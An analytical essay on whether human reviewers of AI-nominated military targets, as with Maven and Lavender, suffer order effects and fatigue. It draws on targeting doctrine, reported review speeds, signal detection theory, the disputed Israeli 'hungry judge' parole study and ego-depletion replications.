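# Order effects and fatigue when people review long series of machine-nominated targets

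## How machine nominations reach a human reviewer and how fast they arrive

Several armed forces now use software that searches satellite images, drone video and intercepted communications for possible targets. Each person, place or object the software puts forward is a *nomination*. A person, the *reviewer*, must then approve or reject the nomination by deciding whether the software has labelled it correctly and whether the law and the orders in force allow an attack on it. A *batch* is the set of nominations that one reviewer handles in one sitting.

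Batches can be long, because software produces nominations much faster than military staffs used to find targets by hand. Psychologists and economists have studied whether people who decide one case after another in other jobs, such as judges, loan officers and umpires, treat the hundredth case the same as the first. An *order effect* occurs when a decision changes because of the case's place in the series rather than its merits. A reviewer may also get worse after hours of work. No published study appears to have examined either problem in the records of real target reviews, so the evidence has to come from civilian work and a few experiments with soldiers. How far that evidence applies to target review depends on who decides, how many cases they see, and how long they have for each.

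### From sensor data to approval

The best-documented system is the US military's Maven Smart System, which came out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 to get computers to sort through drone footage. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it works. The system takes in data from drones, satellites, radar and other sources. The version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search the images and mark each detection, or possible target, with a yellow box. A human then checks the label. From the same screen, the user can select a detected target, compare the aircraft or launchers within reach by time, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result.

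An early trial had the simplest version of this sequence, with one suggestion and one human response. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an evening in summer 2020 at Fort Liberty, an army base in North Carolina, when a program scanned satellite pictures and suggested a target, a decommissioned tank. The soldiers at the screens agreed, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

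In a real operation there should be more between the answer and the rocket. The U.S. Army's *FM 3-60* (2023), the service's targeting manual, separates two checks that outsiders tend to run together. *Vetting* is a check on the intelligence: is the thing correctly identified, is it where the file puts it, does it do what the analysts think it does? It does not cover the law. *Validation* does. At that step targeting staff, with a military lawyer among their advisers, test the candidate against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when troops may use force. Staff also estimate collateral damage, meaning the likely harm to civilians and their property. Then a commander approves the target or does not. A few go higher still: under the U.S. Department of Defense's *JP 3-60* (2018), the doctrine for all the American services together, targets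 with serious political risks or a high probability of collateral damage can need the approval of the Secretary of Defense or the President. (American joint doctrine keeps the word "nomination" for a later moment, when a headquarters puts forward an already validated target for attack. The wider sense given above is the one used here.)

Only some of these steps put one person in front of a long series, and confirming the machine's labels is clearly one of them. GZERO Media (2026) relays an account by the reporter Katrina Manson of an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of Maven at first but came round to it, and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets came up, with little insight into why the machine had flagged them. In vetting and validation, at least on paper, several specialists look at each target and have more time. But a lawyer or intelligence officer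 with sixty candidates to clear by evening is also deciding in series, and so may be the commander at the end of the process. The manuals don't show how often either happens.

Most of the work of targeting happens near the start of the process. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, cite an estimate that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 percent of it. They also warn that outsiders cannot verify at which stage a given system was used, so any account of who reviews what is partly guesswork.

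In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), an army reserve officer and data scientist, points out that in American practice the analyst who finds a fleeting target is rarely the commander who authorises the strike, and he would like to keep it that way. The separation helps if the commander looks at the target afresh, since a tired analyst's mistakes look just like sound work when they are passed on. But Talbert also lists "The AI already checked that" among the most dangerous phrases in operations centres, and one can imagine a commander saying the same of the analyst.

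### Planned targets and targets that turn up

How much time a reviewer has depends first on whether staff planned for the target. *Deliberate targeting* covers known targets that staff have arranged to act against, either at a set time or on call. *Dynamic targeting* covers targets that staff identified too late, or did not select in time, to include in the plan. Some of these are unexpected, while others were already known but had no action planned against them.

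According to the U.S. Army, developing a target takes weeks to months in joint headquarters and potentially minutes to hours at the tactical level. Planned air sorties follow a 72-hour cycle, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks AI tools could now shorten.

Order effects look more worrying in dynamic targeting than in planned targeting. Several people can review a planned target over several days, and a reviewer who is unsure can set the file aside and come back to it. When targets turn up during an operation, the reviewer controls neither their order nor the time between them, and the previous case is still fresh. Not every dynamic target belongs to a long series, though. Time-sensitive targets, as doctrine calls those important enough for a commander to reserve aircraft and sensors for them, are few by design. The targets most exposed to order effects are the ordinary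 vehicles, guns and buildings that software finds in large numbers. Planned targeting can develop the same problem if a headquarters uses software to fill its target lists and then expects a small staff to clear them.

### What the pace figures measure

Published figures on the speed of AI-assisted targeting are easy to misread because some measure strikes, some machine output and some human decisions.

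The largest figures come from Manson (2026), *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles satellite imagery and mapping, told her that the United States could once hit fewer than 100 targets a day, that computer vision raised this to 1,000, and that large language models raised it to 5,000. GZERO Media instead gives 1,000 and 5,000 as the numbers of targets the system could process, and a processed target can still be rejected. Five thousand a day is one every 17 seconds around the clock across the whole force. Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, many of whom presumably never approve a target, so the figure doesn't show how many targets any one person reviews.

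According to CSIS, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, ten times what had been possible before the system. That count excludes nominations that reviewers rejected. People may also have reviewed many of the targets days or weeks earlier, since planned targets are likely to be most concentrated on the opening day of a war. Dividing 24 hours by 1,000 targets gives 86 seconds per target, but this does not measure how long each review took.

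The army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven Smart System through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. According to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), army leaders there hope to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to dismiss targets as well as choose them. Because it counts rejections, this is the closest of the official figures to a reviewer's actual workload, but it is a goal that nobody has reported reaching. The corps did show in its exercises that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people could match the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that served the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

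If the 20 people shared the goal of 1,000 decisions an hour equally, each would make 50, or one every 72 seconds. The shares would probably be far from equal, because some members of a targeting cell study images, some choose among targets, some match targets to weapons and some assess the damage afterwards. If only five of the 20 approve and reject targets, each has 18 seconds per case. If every case needs both an analyst and an approver, the cell has to make 2,000 judgments an hour. Nominations also come in bursts, when a satellite passes over or a column starts to move, so reviewers have less time per case at the busiest moments than these averages suggest. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* describes the goal as helping a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. Taken literally, with one commander looking at every case, that is 3.6 seconds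 each.

The same article reports that the "digital target pass", the transfer of target data to the unit that fires, took 743 minutes in the first exercise in 2020 and now takes less than one minute. This figure measures how quickly data moves between systems, not how long anyone looked at the target.

The only public figure for a single American reviewer is his own estimate. A targeting officer told Bloomberg in 2024 that he could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, against 30 without it. That is 45 seconds per target instead of 120, but the 75 seconds saved may not all be thinking time. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who ran Project Maven in its early years, said in an interview quoted by CSIS that before such tools people spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Cukor has every reason to praise the system, and his percentages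 are plainly rough. Still, if most of the saving is in fetching and lining up data, 45 seconds with Maven could include as much judgment as two minutes without it. The number of judgments in an hour has certainly risen, so each one is now part of a longer series.

### Lavender and the twenty seconds

The shortest reported review times come from Israel's war in Gaza, which began in October 2023. The Israeli military uses at least two tools relevant to nominations. One of them, Habsora, or "the Gospel", points analysts towards buildings and other physical objects. The Brussels research institute GRIP (2025) says it produces up to 100 targets a day, whereas human analysts used to find around 50 a year. According to press accounts summarised in RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*, the analyst only confirms a target before it goes to the commander.

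*Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, draws on the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI in targeting during the war. They said the Lavender system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands* (Meyer, 2024) reports the officers' account that the software gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how many characteristics they shared with known operatives, and that a high score made a person a potential target. One officer said that officers spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. The officers said this continued even though the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. In another part of the testimony, quoted in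 The Guardian's *The Machine Did It Coldly*, an officer describes doing "dozens of them every day" and adding nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

The Israeli military rejects this picture. The IDF told the Guardian that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described the tool in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of operatives eligible for attack, and said its directives oblige analysts to examine each target independently. In a longer statement, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) calls the claim that the tools select targets autonomously "completely false" and sets out three human steps. A trained analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves the identification, and a separate operational commander decides whether to strike. The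 IDF adds that neither Habsora nor Lavender can be the sole basis for identifying a target.

These accounts conflict over what Lavender is, but mostly not over review times, because the military describes its rules while the officers describe what they did in the early weeks of the war. The officers said the army did not require them at that time to check why the machine had picked someone. The military's statements include no review times or rejection rates, so they neither confirm nor refute the 20-second figure. The officers are anonymous, and Meyer notes that Fortune could not verify what they said. The figure is best treated as a serious allegation about one period and a poor basis for general claims about how long reviewers take.

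It is also weaker evidence of fatigue than it first appears. At 20 seconds each, "dozens" of cases a day, say 60, would take only 20 minutes to check. If the officers' account is right, they checked quickly because their superiors had told them a quick check was enough, and a reviewer under that instruction may be just as quick with the first case of the morning as with the last. The officers may still have been exhausted for other reasons. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an international-law blog's comparison of the rival accounts, notes that the military itself describes targeting staff as working "day and night".

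### Two ways for a reviewer to get worse

An *unsound nomination* is one that the reviewer ought to reject on the information available. Some nominations will always be unsound. The officers put the share for Lavender at one in ten, and Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. A reviewer can mistakenly approve an unsound nomination or reject a sound one, and two separate quantities determine how often each mistake occurs.

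*Sensitivity*, written d′, is how well the reviewer tells sound nominations from unsound ones. The *criterion*, written c, is how much evidence of a fault the reviewer needs before rejecting. Both come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate what people can perceive from how willing they are to act on it. Let H be the share of unsound nominations that the reviewer rejects, and F the share of sound ones that the reviewer rejects by mistake. Then

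d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. A reviewer who cannot tell the two kinds apart has H equal to F and a d′ of zero. A higher c means that the reviewer asks for more evidence of a fault, and so approves more of everything, sound and unsound alike.

Take an invented batch of 100 nominations, 10 of them unsound.

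| Reviewer | Unsound: rejected | Unsound: approved | Sound: rejected | Sound: approved | Approval rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start of a shift | 8 | 2 | 9 | 81 | 83% | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Later, with a higher criterion | 6 | 4 | 3 | 87 | 91% | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| Later, with lower sensitivity | 6 | 4 | 20 | 70 | 74% | 1.0 | 0.3 |

The fresh reviewer approved two unsound nominations, and the later reviewers approved four each. One of the later reviewers is now approving more nominations overall than before, and the other fewer. Someone who watched only the approval rate would worry about the first and might think the second was being careful.

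A further complication is *automation bias*, which means giving a machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants. Talbert distinguishes it from an earlier problem, in which the software filters out alternatives and the commander never sees them. A reviewer cannot fix that problem by being more alert. Automation bias also differs from order effects, because a reviewer may trust the machine too much at a constant rate from the first case of the day to the last, making bad decisions that have nothing to do with a case's place in the series.

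A nomination's place in the series could matter for three reasons. One is *drift toward approval*, a rise in the approval rate over a batch or shift that the quality of the cases does not explain. In the table's terms, the criterion gradually rises because, after two hundred sound nominations, the reviewer expects the next one to be sound too and has got into the habit of clicking "accept".

The cases just before a nomination can also affect how a reviewer judges it. An ordinary nomination may look weak after a very strong one, leading the reviewer to reject it, which is a *contrast effect*. Or the strong case may make the next one seem stronger, which psychologists call *assimilation*. A reviewer who has approved nine in a row may also begin to feel that a rejection is due, whatever the tenth looks like.

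The last effect is fatigue over a shift, and it too could raise or lower the approval rate. A tired reviewer may choose whichever answer takes the least effort, which on most screens will be approval. But fatigue may also make it harder to tell sound nominations from unsound ones, and if the reviewer's criterion for approval doesn't change, the approval rate then falls, as in the bottom row of the table.

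These effects could occur together in the same person and partly cancel. Suppose that by the end of the shift the reviewer's sensitivity has dropped to 1.1 and the criterion has risen to about 0.6. Given another 100 nominations, 10 of them unsound, the reviewer would reject 5 of the unsound ones and 12 of the sound ones. The approval rate would be 83 percent, the same as at the start, but the number of unsound nominations approved would have risen from two to five.

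## The Israeli parole study and the dispute over hungry judges

The best-known evidence that a case's place in a series can change its outcome comes from two parole boards in Israel. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, found that judges granted about 65 percent of prisoners' requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end. The rate returned to about 65 percent after a food break. The "hungry judge" soon became a common example of human weakness. Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, counted more than 1,400 citations of the study and found legal writers using it to argue for automated aids in court, but concludes that the effect is not real.

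### Eight judges, fifty days

A judge headed each of the two boards, with a criminologist and a social worker as advisers. The boards handled about 40 percent of the country's parole requests. The researchers obtained 1,112 rulings that eight judges made on 50 days over ten months. The judges had 22 years of experience on average. Nearly four in five of the requests were for parole, and most of the rest were for a change of terms, such as the removal of a tracking device.

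A judge ruled on between 14 and 35 cases a day and spent about six minutes on each. A late-morning snack and lunch split the day into three sessions. The judge chose when to take these breaks, sometimes after only two cases and once after 28. The researchers counted a ruling as favourable if the judge granted the request. They counted a deferral as a refusal because it also left the prisoner's situation unchanged. By this count, the judges refused 64 percent of requests, and almost half of those refusals were deferrals.

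The decline would mean little if weaker cases simply came later. To check, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor multiplies the odds of a favourable ruling (a 65 percent chance means odds of 65 to 35). In simplified form it was

log [p / (1 − p)] = judge + a × (rulings so far that day) + early place + session + case facts

where p is the probability of a favourable ruling. "Early place" stands for nine separate terms, one for each of the first three cases in each session. The case facts were the gravity of the crime, previous imprisonments, months served and whether a rehabilitation programme was waiting, along with the prisoner's sex and ethnicity.

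Each further ruling in the day cut the odds of a favourable decision by about 7 percent. The first case of the day also had odds 2.3 times those of later cases in the same session. The ratio was 2.9 for the first case after the snack and nearly 18 for the first case after lunch. The pattern is a little less regular than in the famous graph, since only six of the nine early positions were statistically significant, and the third case after lunch did slightly worse than the cases after it. But all eight judges were more generous at the start of sessions than at the end. Among the case facts, only previous imprisonments and the rehabilitation programme made a consistent difference.

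Danziger and colleagues also tested whether judges had a daily quota of favourable rulings in mind and became stricter once they had filled it. They added the share of requests granted so far that day to the regression and found the opposite effect. Judges who had granted a larger share were more likely to grant the next request.

The most useful result for setting limits on a reviewer's work may be a regression in the supplementary tables that included both minutes elapsed and cases decided since the last break. Each case decided cut the odds of a favorable ruling by about 20 percent, while the effect of minutes was indistinguishable from zero. The researchers took this as a hint that deciding cases wears judges down more than the passing of time does. If the same were true of target review, limiting the number of nominations would help more than limiting hours.

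It is only a hint, because minutes and cases rose together (their correlation was 0.72). The number of cases could also predict the next ruling without anybody getting tired. If two judges have both been sitting for an hour and one has decided more cases, that judge's cases were shorter. Short cases were mostly refusals, and refusals tended to follow refusals. Controlling for the share of requests granted so far that day barely changed the result, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a day's average can hide a run of refusals within one session.

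### Who came last

The researchers gave several reasons for treating the order of cases as unplanned. They said the boards heard cases in the order in which the prisoners' lawyers arrived. The lawyers waited where they could not see the hearings and left by another door, so those still waiting could not learn when the judge had eaten. Judges chose when to take breaks, but a clerk gave them the details of each case only when the prisoner came in. Lunch began at any time from 12:46 to 2:10, which made it hard for prison staff to schedule particular cases right after it.

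The records seemed to show little relation between a case's position and its facts. Of 20 correlations between the two, four were significant, all of them small and in no consistent direction. The first three cases in a session involved slightly more serious crimes than the last three, which should have made the early rulings harsher. Nobody involved seems to have known of a pattern to exploit. None of 23 lawyers named a case's position as an influence on rulings, and 15 of 16 board members said that position and outcome were unrelated.

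Jeffrey Rachlinski, who studies judges at Cornell Law School, doubted the finding from the beginning. In *Scientific American*'s *Hungry Judges Dispense Rough Justice* (2011), he said it was too neat to be plausible. He suspected that the judges had ordered their cases without the researchers noticing, and he wanted to see the finding replicated with another group of judges.

Later that year, Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard described the hidden order of the cases, drawing on their own data and on interviews with people who took part in the hearings, including a judge. They reported that the board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without lawyers usually came last within a session. According to figures Chatziathanasiou quotes from their letter, prisoners without lawyers made up about a third of cases and won 15 percent of the time, compared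 with 35 percent for prisoners with lawyers. They also suspected that lawyers with several clients presented their strongest case first.

The objection is good, and part of it follows from the original account, because if lawyers' arrival times set the order, something else must have set it for prisoners without lawyers. But the objection can't explain the whole fall in the success rate. Even if every prisoner at the start of a session had a lawyer and none at the end did, the letter's figures imply a fall from 35 to 15 percent, which is 20 points, and the reported fall was more than 60. Lawyers putting their best cases first could add to the 20 points, though nobody has measured how much.

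In their reply, Danziger and colleagues added legal representation to every regression and reported that case order and meal breaks still predicted the rulings. They got the same result after removing the deferrals. Lawyers with more than one client appeared less than once a day on average, too rarely to produce the jumps after meals. They had less evidence on the grouping of cases by prison, because they knew which prisons the inmates came from for only five days. On all five, though, inmates from the same prison appeared both before and after a break.

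They did not report how much of the decline remained after they accounted for lawyers. This omission matters because an effect can lose half its size and still be statistically significant. Chatziathanasiou noticed the omission, as did Glöckner (2016) in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*.

### A decline without a tired judge

Glöckner's own objection holds even if the order of cases is random. Favourable rulings took 7.37 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.21. A judge who wants lunch, and who can roughly tell a long case from a short one, will not start a long one just before the break. The cases heard late in a session will therefore mostly be short, and short cases are mostly refusals. Glöckner calls this loss of favourable cases from the late positions *selective dropout*.

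He wrote a simulation to see how large a decline this could produce. It begins with 10,000 cases in random order, 36 percent of which deserve a favourable ruling, as in the real data. Each case gets a duration drawn at random around the real average for its type. The simulated judge makes no errors, never tires, and has 60 minutes per session. She takes the cases in order until the next one would run past the limit, and that case becomes the first of the next session. Glöckner then calculated the share of favourable rulings at each position, as the parole researchers had done.

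The share of favourable rulings starts at about 45 percent and drops towards zero, even though the judge decides cases in the same way throughout. With five minutes left in a session, only 12 percent of favourable cases are short enough to fit, against 46 percent of unfavourable ones. Out of 100 possible next cases, 36 are favourable and 64 are unfavourable, so about 4 favourable cases and 29 unfavourable ones would fit. The judge would therefore start 33 or 34 of the 100, and about 13 percent of those would be favourable.

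The calculation also explains the recovery after the break. She puts off the other 66 cases, about 32 of which are favourable. These cases open the next session, and nearly half of them are favourable, compared with a base rate of 36 percent.

The table extends the example to other times, using the same bell-shaped distributions of case length (each with a standard deviation of two minutes).

| Minutes left | Favourable cases that fit | Unfavourable cases that fit | Favourable share of cases started |
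|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | nearly all | nearly all | 36% |
| 8 | 62% | 92% | 28% |
| 5 | 12% | 46% | 13% |
| 3 | 1% | 13% | 6% |

Sessions end after different numbers of cases, so the eighth case is close to the break in some sessions and in the middle of others. Averaging across sessions spreads the drop over many positions and makes it look like a steady decline.

A second problem is how the researchers drew the graph. Because few sessions were very long, they plotted only the first 95 percent of the data from each session. Suppose a judge does not know how long the next case will take and stops after whichever case overruns the time limit. A long case is more likely than a short one to be in progress when the time runs out, so with the average durations above, the overrunning case will be favourable about 44 percent of the time rather than 36. Because that case is also the last of its session,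 cutting the end of the data removes a disproportionate share of favourable rulings and makes the late positions look harsher than they were.

In Glöckner's simulations, the 95 percent cut made the decline steeper for a judge who looked ahead. For a judge who did not, a decline appeared only when Glöckner added both the cut and a slight tendency for each ruling to resemble the last, which together produced a fall of roughly 15 points. Danziger and colleagues describe the cut only for their graphs, so it probably does not explain their regression results.

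Glöckner's argument is weakest in assuming that real judges could look ahead to the next case. The parole researchers said they could not. Glöckner answers that judges would need very little to go on, such as the thickness of a file, the kind of request, or the sight of a lawyer waiting. The researchers tested whether the facts of a case predicted a break and found no link, but they tested the case the judge had just finished, while his argument concerns the next one. In the same test, they found that judges were more likely to take a break when they had granted a larger share of that day's requests, which supports Glöckner. If so, the sessions that reached a fifteenth case were disproportionately harsh, and the right-hand end of the graph reflects harsh sessions more than tired judges.

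Glöckner claims to explain only part of the result. His simulated sessions opened with 45 percent favorable rulings, while the real ones opened with 65 percent. He finds the high rate at the start of the day especially hard to explain, since judges were unlikely to carry cases over to the next day. He estimates that time management could explain a fall of 15 to 45 points, depending on how much the judges could foresee. After reviewing the same arguments, Chatziathanasiou concludes that "there is no 'hungry judge' effect". That doesn't follow, because a simulation cannot show that these judges did not tire. It shows that a judge who never tires could have produced much of the pattern, which is a reason to distrust the size of the reported effect.

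### Is the effect too big to be true?

The psychologist Daniel Lakens thought that nobody needed to find the flaw. In a 2017 blog post, *Impossibly Hungry Judges*, he argued that the effect was simply too large for any psychological cause. The argument relies on a common measure of effect size, d, which is the difference between two groups divided by the spread within them. (It is related to the d′ used for a reviewer's sensitivity, but here it compares early rulings with late ones.) To get d from two percentages, one takes the ratio of their odds and converts it:

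d = ln(odds ratio) × √3 / π

A fall from 65 to 5 percent gives an odds ratio of 35 and a Cohen's d of 1.96. According to Lakens, the height difference between young Dutch men and women, about 13 centimetres, is an effect of the same size. The effects near 2 that he found in a large review of social psychology were close to tautologies, such as the finding that leaders have charisma. If hunger affected people this strongly, he wrote, society "would fall into minor chaos every day at 11:45", and nobody would schedule surgery before lunch.

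This is a sound reason for suspicion. Laboratory studies of mental depletion, the mechanism the parole researchers had in mind, find effects many times smaller. But Lakens also argues that the effect is impossible, so the finding should be dismissed unless somebody explains it, which is harder to defend.

His figure depends heavily on the last few positions in the graph. Danziger and colleagues mention in their supplement that when only 80 percent of the cases in each session are plotted, the fall is about 45 percentage points. A fall from 65 to 20 percent gives a d of 1.1, which is still a big effect but much smaller than the one in the Dutch height comparison.

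Another difficulty is that d compares the shift in rulings with the variety among the cases. If many prisoners had middling claims to parole, a small change in the judge's standard would reverse many rulings and produce a large d. Surgery is also a poor comparison, because a surgeon cannot defer an operation halfway through, whereas a parole judge can easily put off a case, and almost half of the refusals were deferrals. Habits and office routines can produce effects of any size, without a psychological limit. For example, the chance of being served at a post office falls from near certainty to zero at closing time.

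The decline appeared in the boards' records, whatever caused it, yet 15 of the 16 board members who answered the survey believed there was none. This makes the claim that people would already have noticed such an effect the weakest of the arguments. People can miss a pattern they work within, so a reviewer, or a reviewer's commander, who reports that the last hour of a shift feels no different from the first may be wrong.

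What Lakens's argument does rule out, fairly convincingly, is that hunger or depletion alone took the rate from 65 percent to nothing.

### New rulings from the same boards

The best later evidence comes from the same Israeli setting. In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) studied whether early release makes prisoners more or less likely to reoffend. They treated a case's place in the series as a kind of lottery for parole, so they first had to show that place affected the rulings. They collected 2,360 new cases from 2005, 2006 and 2008, and kept 804 parole rulings after dropping postponements, requests to change terms and several other groups.

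The chance of parole fell from about 60 percent early in a session to around 30 percent late in the session. After controlling for the judge, the session, the weekday and the facts of the case, each later place in the order lowered a prisoner's chance by 1.38 percentage points, or about 14 points over ten places. The fall from 60 to 30 percent corresponds to an effect size (d) of about 0.7, roughly a third of the figure that Lakens called impossible. The researchers suggest that their results differ from those of the 2011 study partly because they kept the last 5 percent of cases, which fits Glöckner's warning about dropping them.

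The new data also allow a better test of the dispute over lawyers. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard were right that legal representation varied with a case's position, and it was the only one of the 12 characteristics Meier and colleagues checked that did. Prisoners in the first three places were 17 percentage points more likely to have a lawyer than those behind them, and having a lawyer was associated with an 18-point higher chance of parole. Multiplying these two differences shows that lawyers could explain about 3 points of the gap between early and late cases. The decline also appeared when the researchers looked separately at prisoners with and without lawyers.

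They then tested Glöckner's account. If judges put long cases off until after the break, cases at the start of a session should be longer than those at the end, but length hardly changed with position. Leaving out the last case or the last five minutes of every session made little difference to the decline. Removing the first three cases or the last three reduced the decline but did not eliminate it. Judges may still have managed their time in ways that these tests miss, but time management now looks weak as an explanation for the whole decline.

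This is not quite the second group of judges that Rachlinski asked for, because the data come from the same parole system. Two of the four researchers also worked on the original study, and a confidentiality agreement with the courts keeps the team from distributing the files. The paper's conclusions about reoffending also depend on the order effect being real. Øystein Daljord, Oleg Urminsky and Ureta provided some outside support when they re-examined the 2011 data in 2017. According to Meier and colleagues, the three found the same main patterns, including no link between prisoners' characteristics and their place in the order. They did not think that simply falling back on the usual answer could explain everything in the data.

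In other courts, later cases don't always do worse. Meier and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Plonsky and others in which asylum judges, who decided no more than five cases a day, were less likely to grant asylum to the earlier applicants. Five cases may be too few to tire anyone, so this does not refute the parole result.

### Judges who really were hungry

The judges in both Israeli data sets ate during every break, so the data cannot separate the effects of food and rest. *Ramadan fasting increases leniency in judges from Pakistan and India* (Mehmood, Seror and Chen, 2023) comes closer to testing the effect of hunger. It examined about half a million criminal cases before some 10,000 judges over half a century. During Ramadan, observant Muslims neither eat nor drink in daylight. The month moves through the seasons from year to year, and day length also depends on latitude, so the hours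 of fasting varied for reasons unrelated to the cases. Courts assigned the cases to judges at random.

Muslim judges acquitted more often during the Ramadan fast, the opposite of what would be expected if hunger made judges harsh. The news report *Judges fasting for Ramadan are more lenient* (2023) puts the rise at around 40 percent on average, with judges 10 percent more likely to acquit for each additional hour without food and water. Judges who were not Muslim showed no such rise, so it is unlikely that the courts simply had easier cases that month. Appeals and reversals of the fasting judges' decisions went down, so the extra acquittals do not look like carelessness.

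Ramadan involves prayer and charity as well as fasting, and Mehmood and colleagues describe their subject as the ritual, not hunger alone. A religious duty to be merciful could outweigh a bad temper before sunset. They also did not examine where a case fell in the day's list, so their study provides no evidence about order effects. But their results make it very hard to maintain the popular version of the parole finding, that hungry judges are harsher.

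Research on other kinds of tiredness is less settled. Cho and colleagues found in 2017 that American judges gave longer sentences when they had lost sleep because of the change to daylight saving time. Chatziathanasiou considers such research, like studies of weather and football results, less robust than the work on judges' ideology, and points out that the legal scholar Holger Spamann has repeatedly rebutted such findings.

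The evidence therefore supports a smaller effect, in one parole system. Prisoners heard later after a break were less likely to get parole, with a drop of roughly 15 to 30 percentage points from the start of a session to its end, and neither legal representation nor the judges' time management seems to explain all of it. Hunger is an unlikely cause. Tiredness from making decisions is more plausible, but nobody measured how tired the judges were.

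### Refusal as the easy answer

The parole judges became more likely to deny parole as a session went on. If the same pattern held in target review, tired reviewers would reject more nominations, and the danger late in a shift would be missed targets rather than wrongful strikes. Yet the study is often cited for the opposite worry, that tired officials will approve cases without proper scrutiny.

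Danziger and colleagues explained the pattern by arguing that refusing took less effort and left the prisoner where he was. They had some evidence about effort, since favourable rulings took two minutes longer and needed written verdicts of about 90 words, against 47 for refusals. In target review, rejecting a nomination leaves things as they are, but approving is probably quicker on most screens, particularly if a rejection requires a written reason. The parole study suggests at most that tired reviewers will lean toward whichever answer takes less effort, which is not by itself grounds for predicting that they will approve strikes.

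Some cases described in the supplement may resemble target review more closely than the contested hearings do. About five times a day, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer brought the judge an agreement that needed only approval. The judges approved every one in the sample. The researchers excluded these cases because they did not regard them as real decisions. Agreement between opposing lawyers is a much better reason to approve something than a software score is, so the perfect record does not prove that the judges were careless. Still, the same judges who were refusing contested requests late in a session approved these agreements whenever they came up.

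The pace also differs greatly. The parole judges made about 23 contested rulings in a day. The American targeting officer who reckoned he could sign off on 80 targets an hour would pass 23 in about 17 minutes. The parole data don't show how a person's judgment changes after several hundred decisions.

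## Whether making many decisions pushes people back to their usual answer

Danziger and colleagues attributed the decline in parole to *decision fatigue*. *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2025) defines this as a tendency to make less effortful decisions as the burden of earlier effortful ones builds up. Less effortful decisions aren't necessarily wrong. But if deciding does tire people this way, they should give their easy or habitual answer more often late in a batch, and a reviewer who usually approves would drift toward approval.

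### A drained resource or a rising cost

In 1998 the psychologist Roy Baumeister and his colleagues proposed that self-control draws on a limited mental resource, so using it leaves less for the next task. They called this *ego depletion*. Ten years later Kathleen Vohs and others argued that making choices drains the same resource.

The usual experiment has two tasks. Half the participants begin with a task that demands self-control, the other half begin with an easier version, and then everyone does the same second task. If the theory is right, the first group should do worse on the second task. Many small studies found this, and groups of laboratories then repeated the experiment together, with the method fixed in advance. *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016) reported an effect of d = 0.04, with a 95 percent interval from −0.07 to 0.15, among 2,141 people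 tested in 23 laboratories.

Defenders of the theory objected that the tasks were not typical, so Vohs led a larger test with tasks that depletion specialists had proposed. *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021) reports results from 36 laboratories and 3,531 people. Some participants crossed out the letter "e" in a text under easier or harder rules, then worked on unsolvable puzzles until they gave up. Others wrote a story with or without awkward restrictions, then answered estimation questions. The effect was d = 0.06, which means that a random member of the depleted group would do worse than a random member of the other group about 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

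Vohs and colleagues excluded 30 percent of participants under their own rules. With everyone included, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant, and it looked larger in people who reported more fatigue. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, think the test is inconclusive. *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, a defence of the theory, blames journals for rejecting positive findings. That may have happened to individual papers, but it can't explain the 23-laboratory result, because the Association for Psychological Science accepted the plan for that test before the laboratories ran it.

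A later test, reported by Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) in *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, did find an effect. They suspected that earlier experiments had not tired anybody, so they had people spend 30 to 40 minutes on a demanding task that required looking away from a sudden signal. The participants then did a "go/no-go" task, in which they had to respond to most signals and hold back on a few. Across 14 samples and 2,078 people, the effect was between 0.31 and 0.35 and hardly varied between samples. The go/no-go task is a little like target review, since a reviewer who has approved a long run of sound nominations has to hold back when an unsound one appears.

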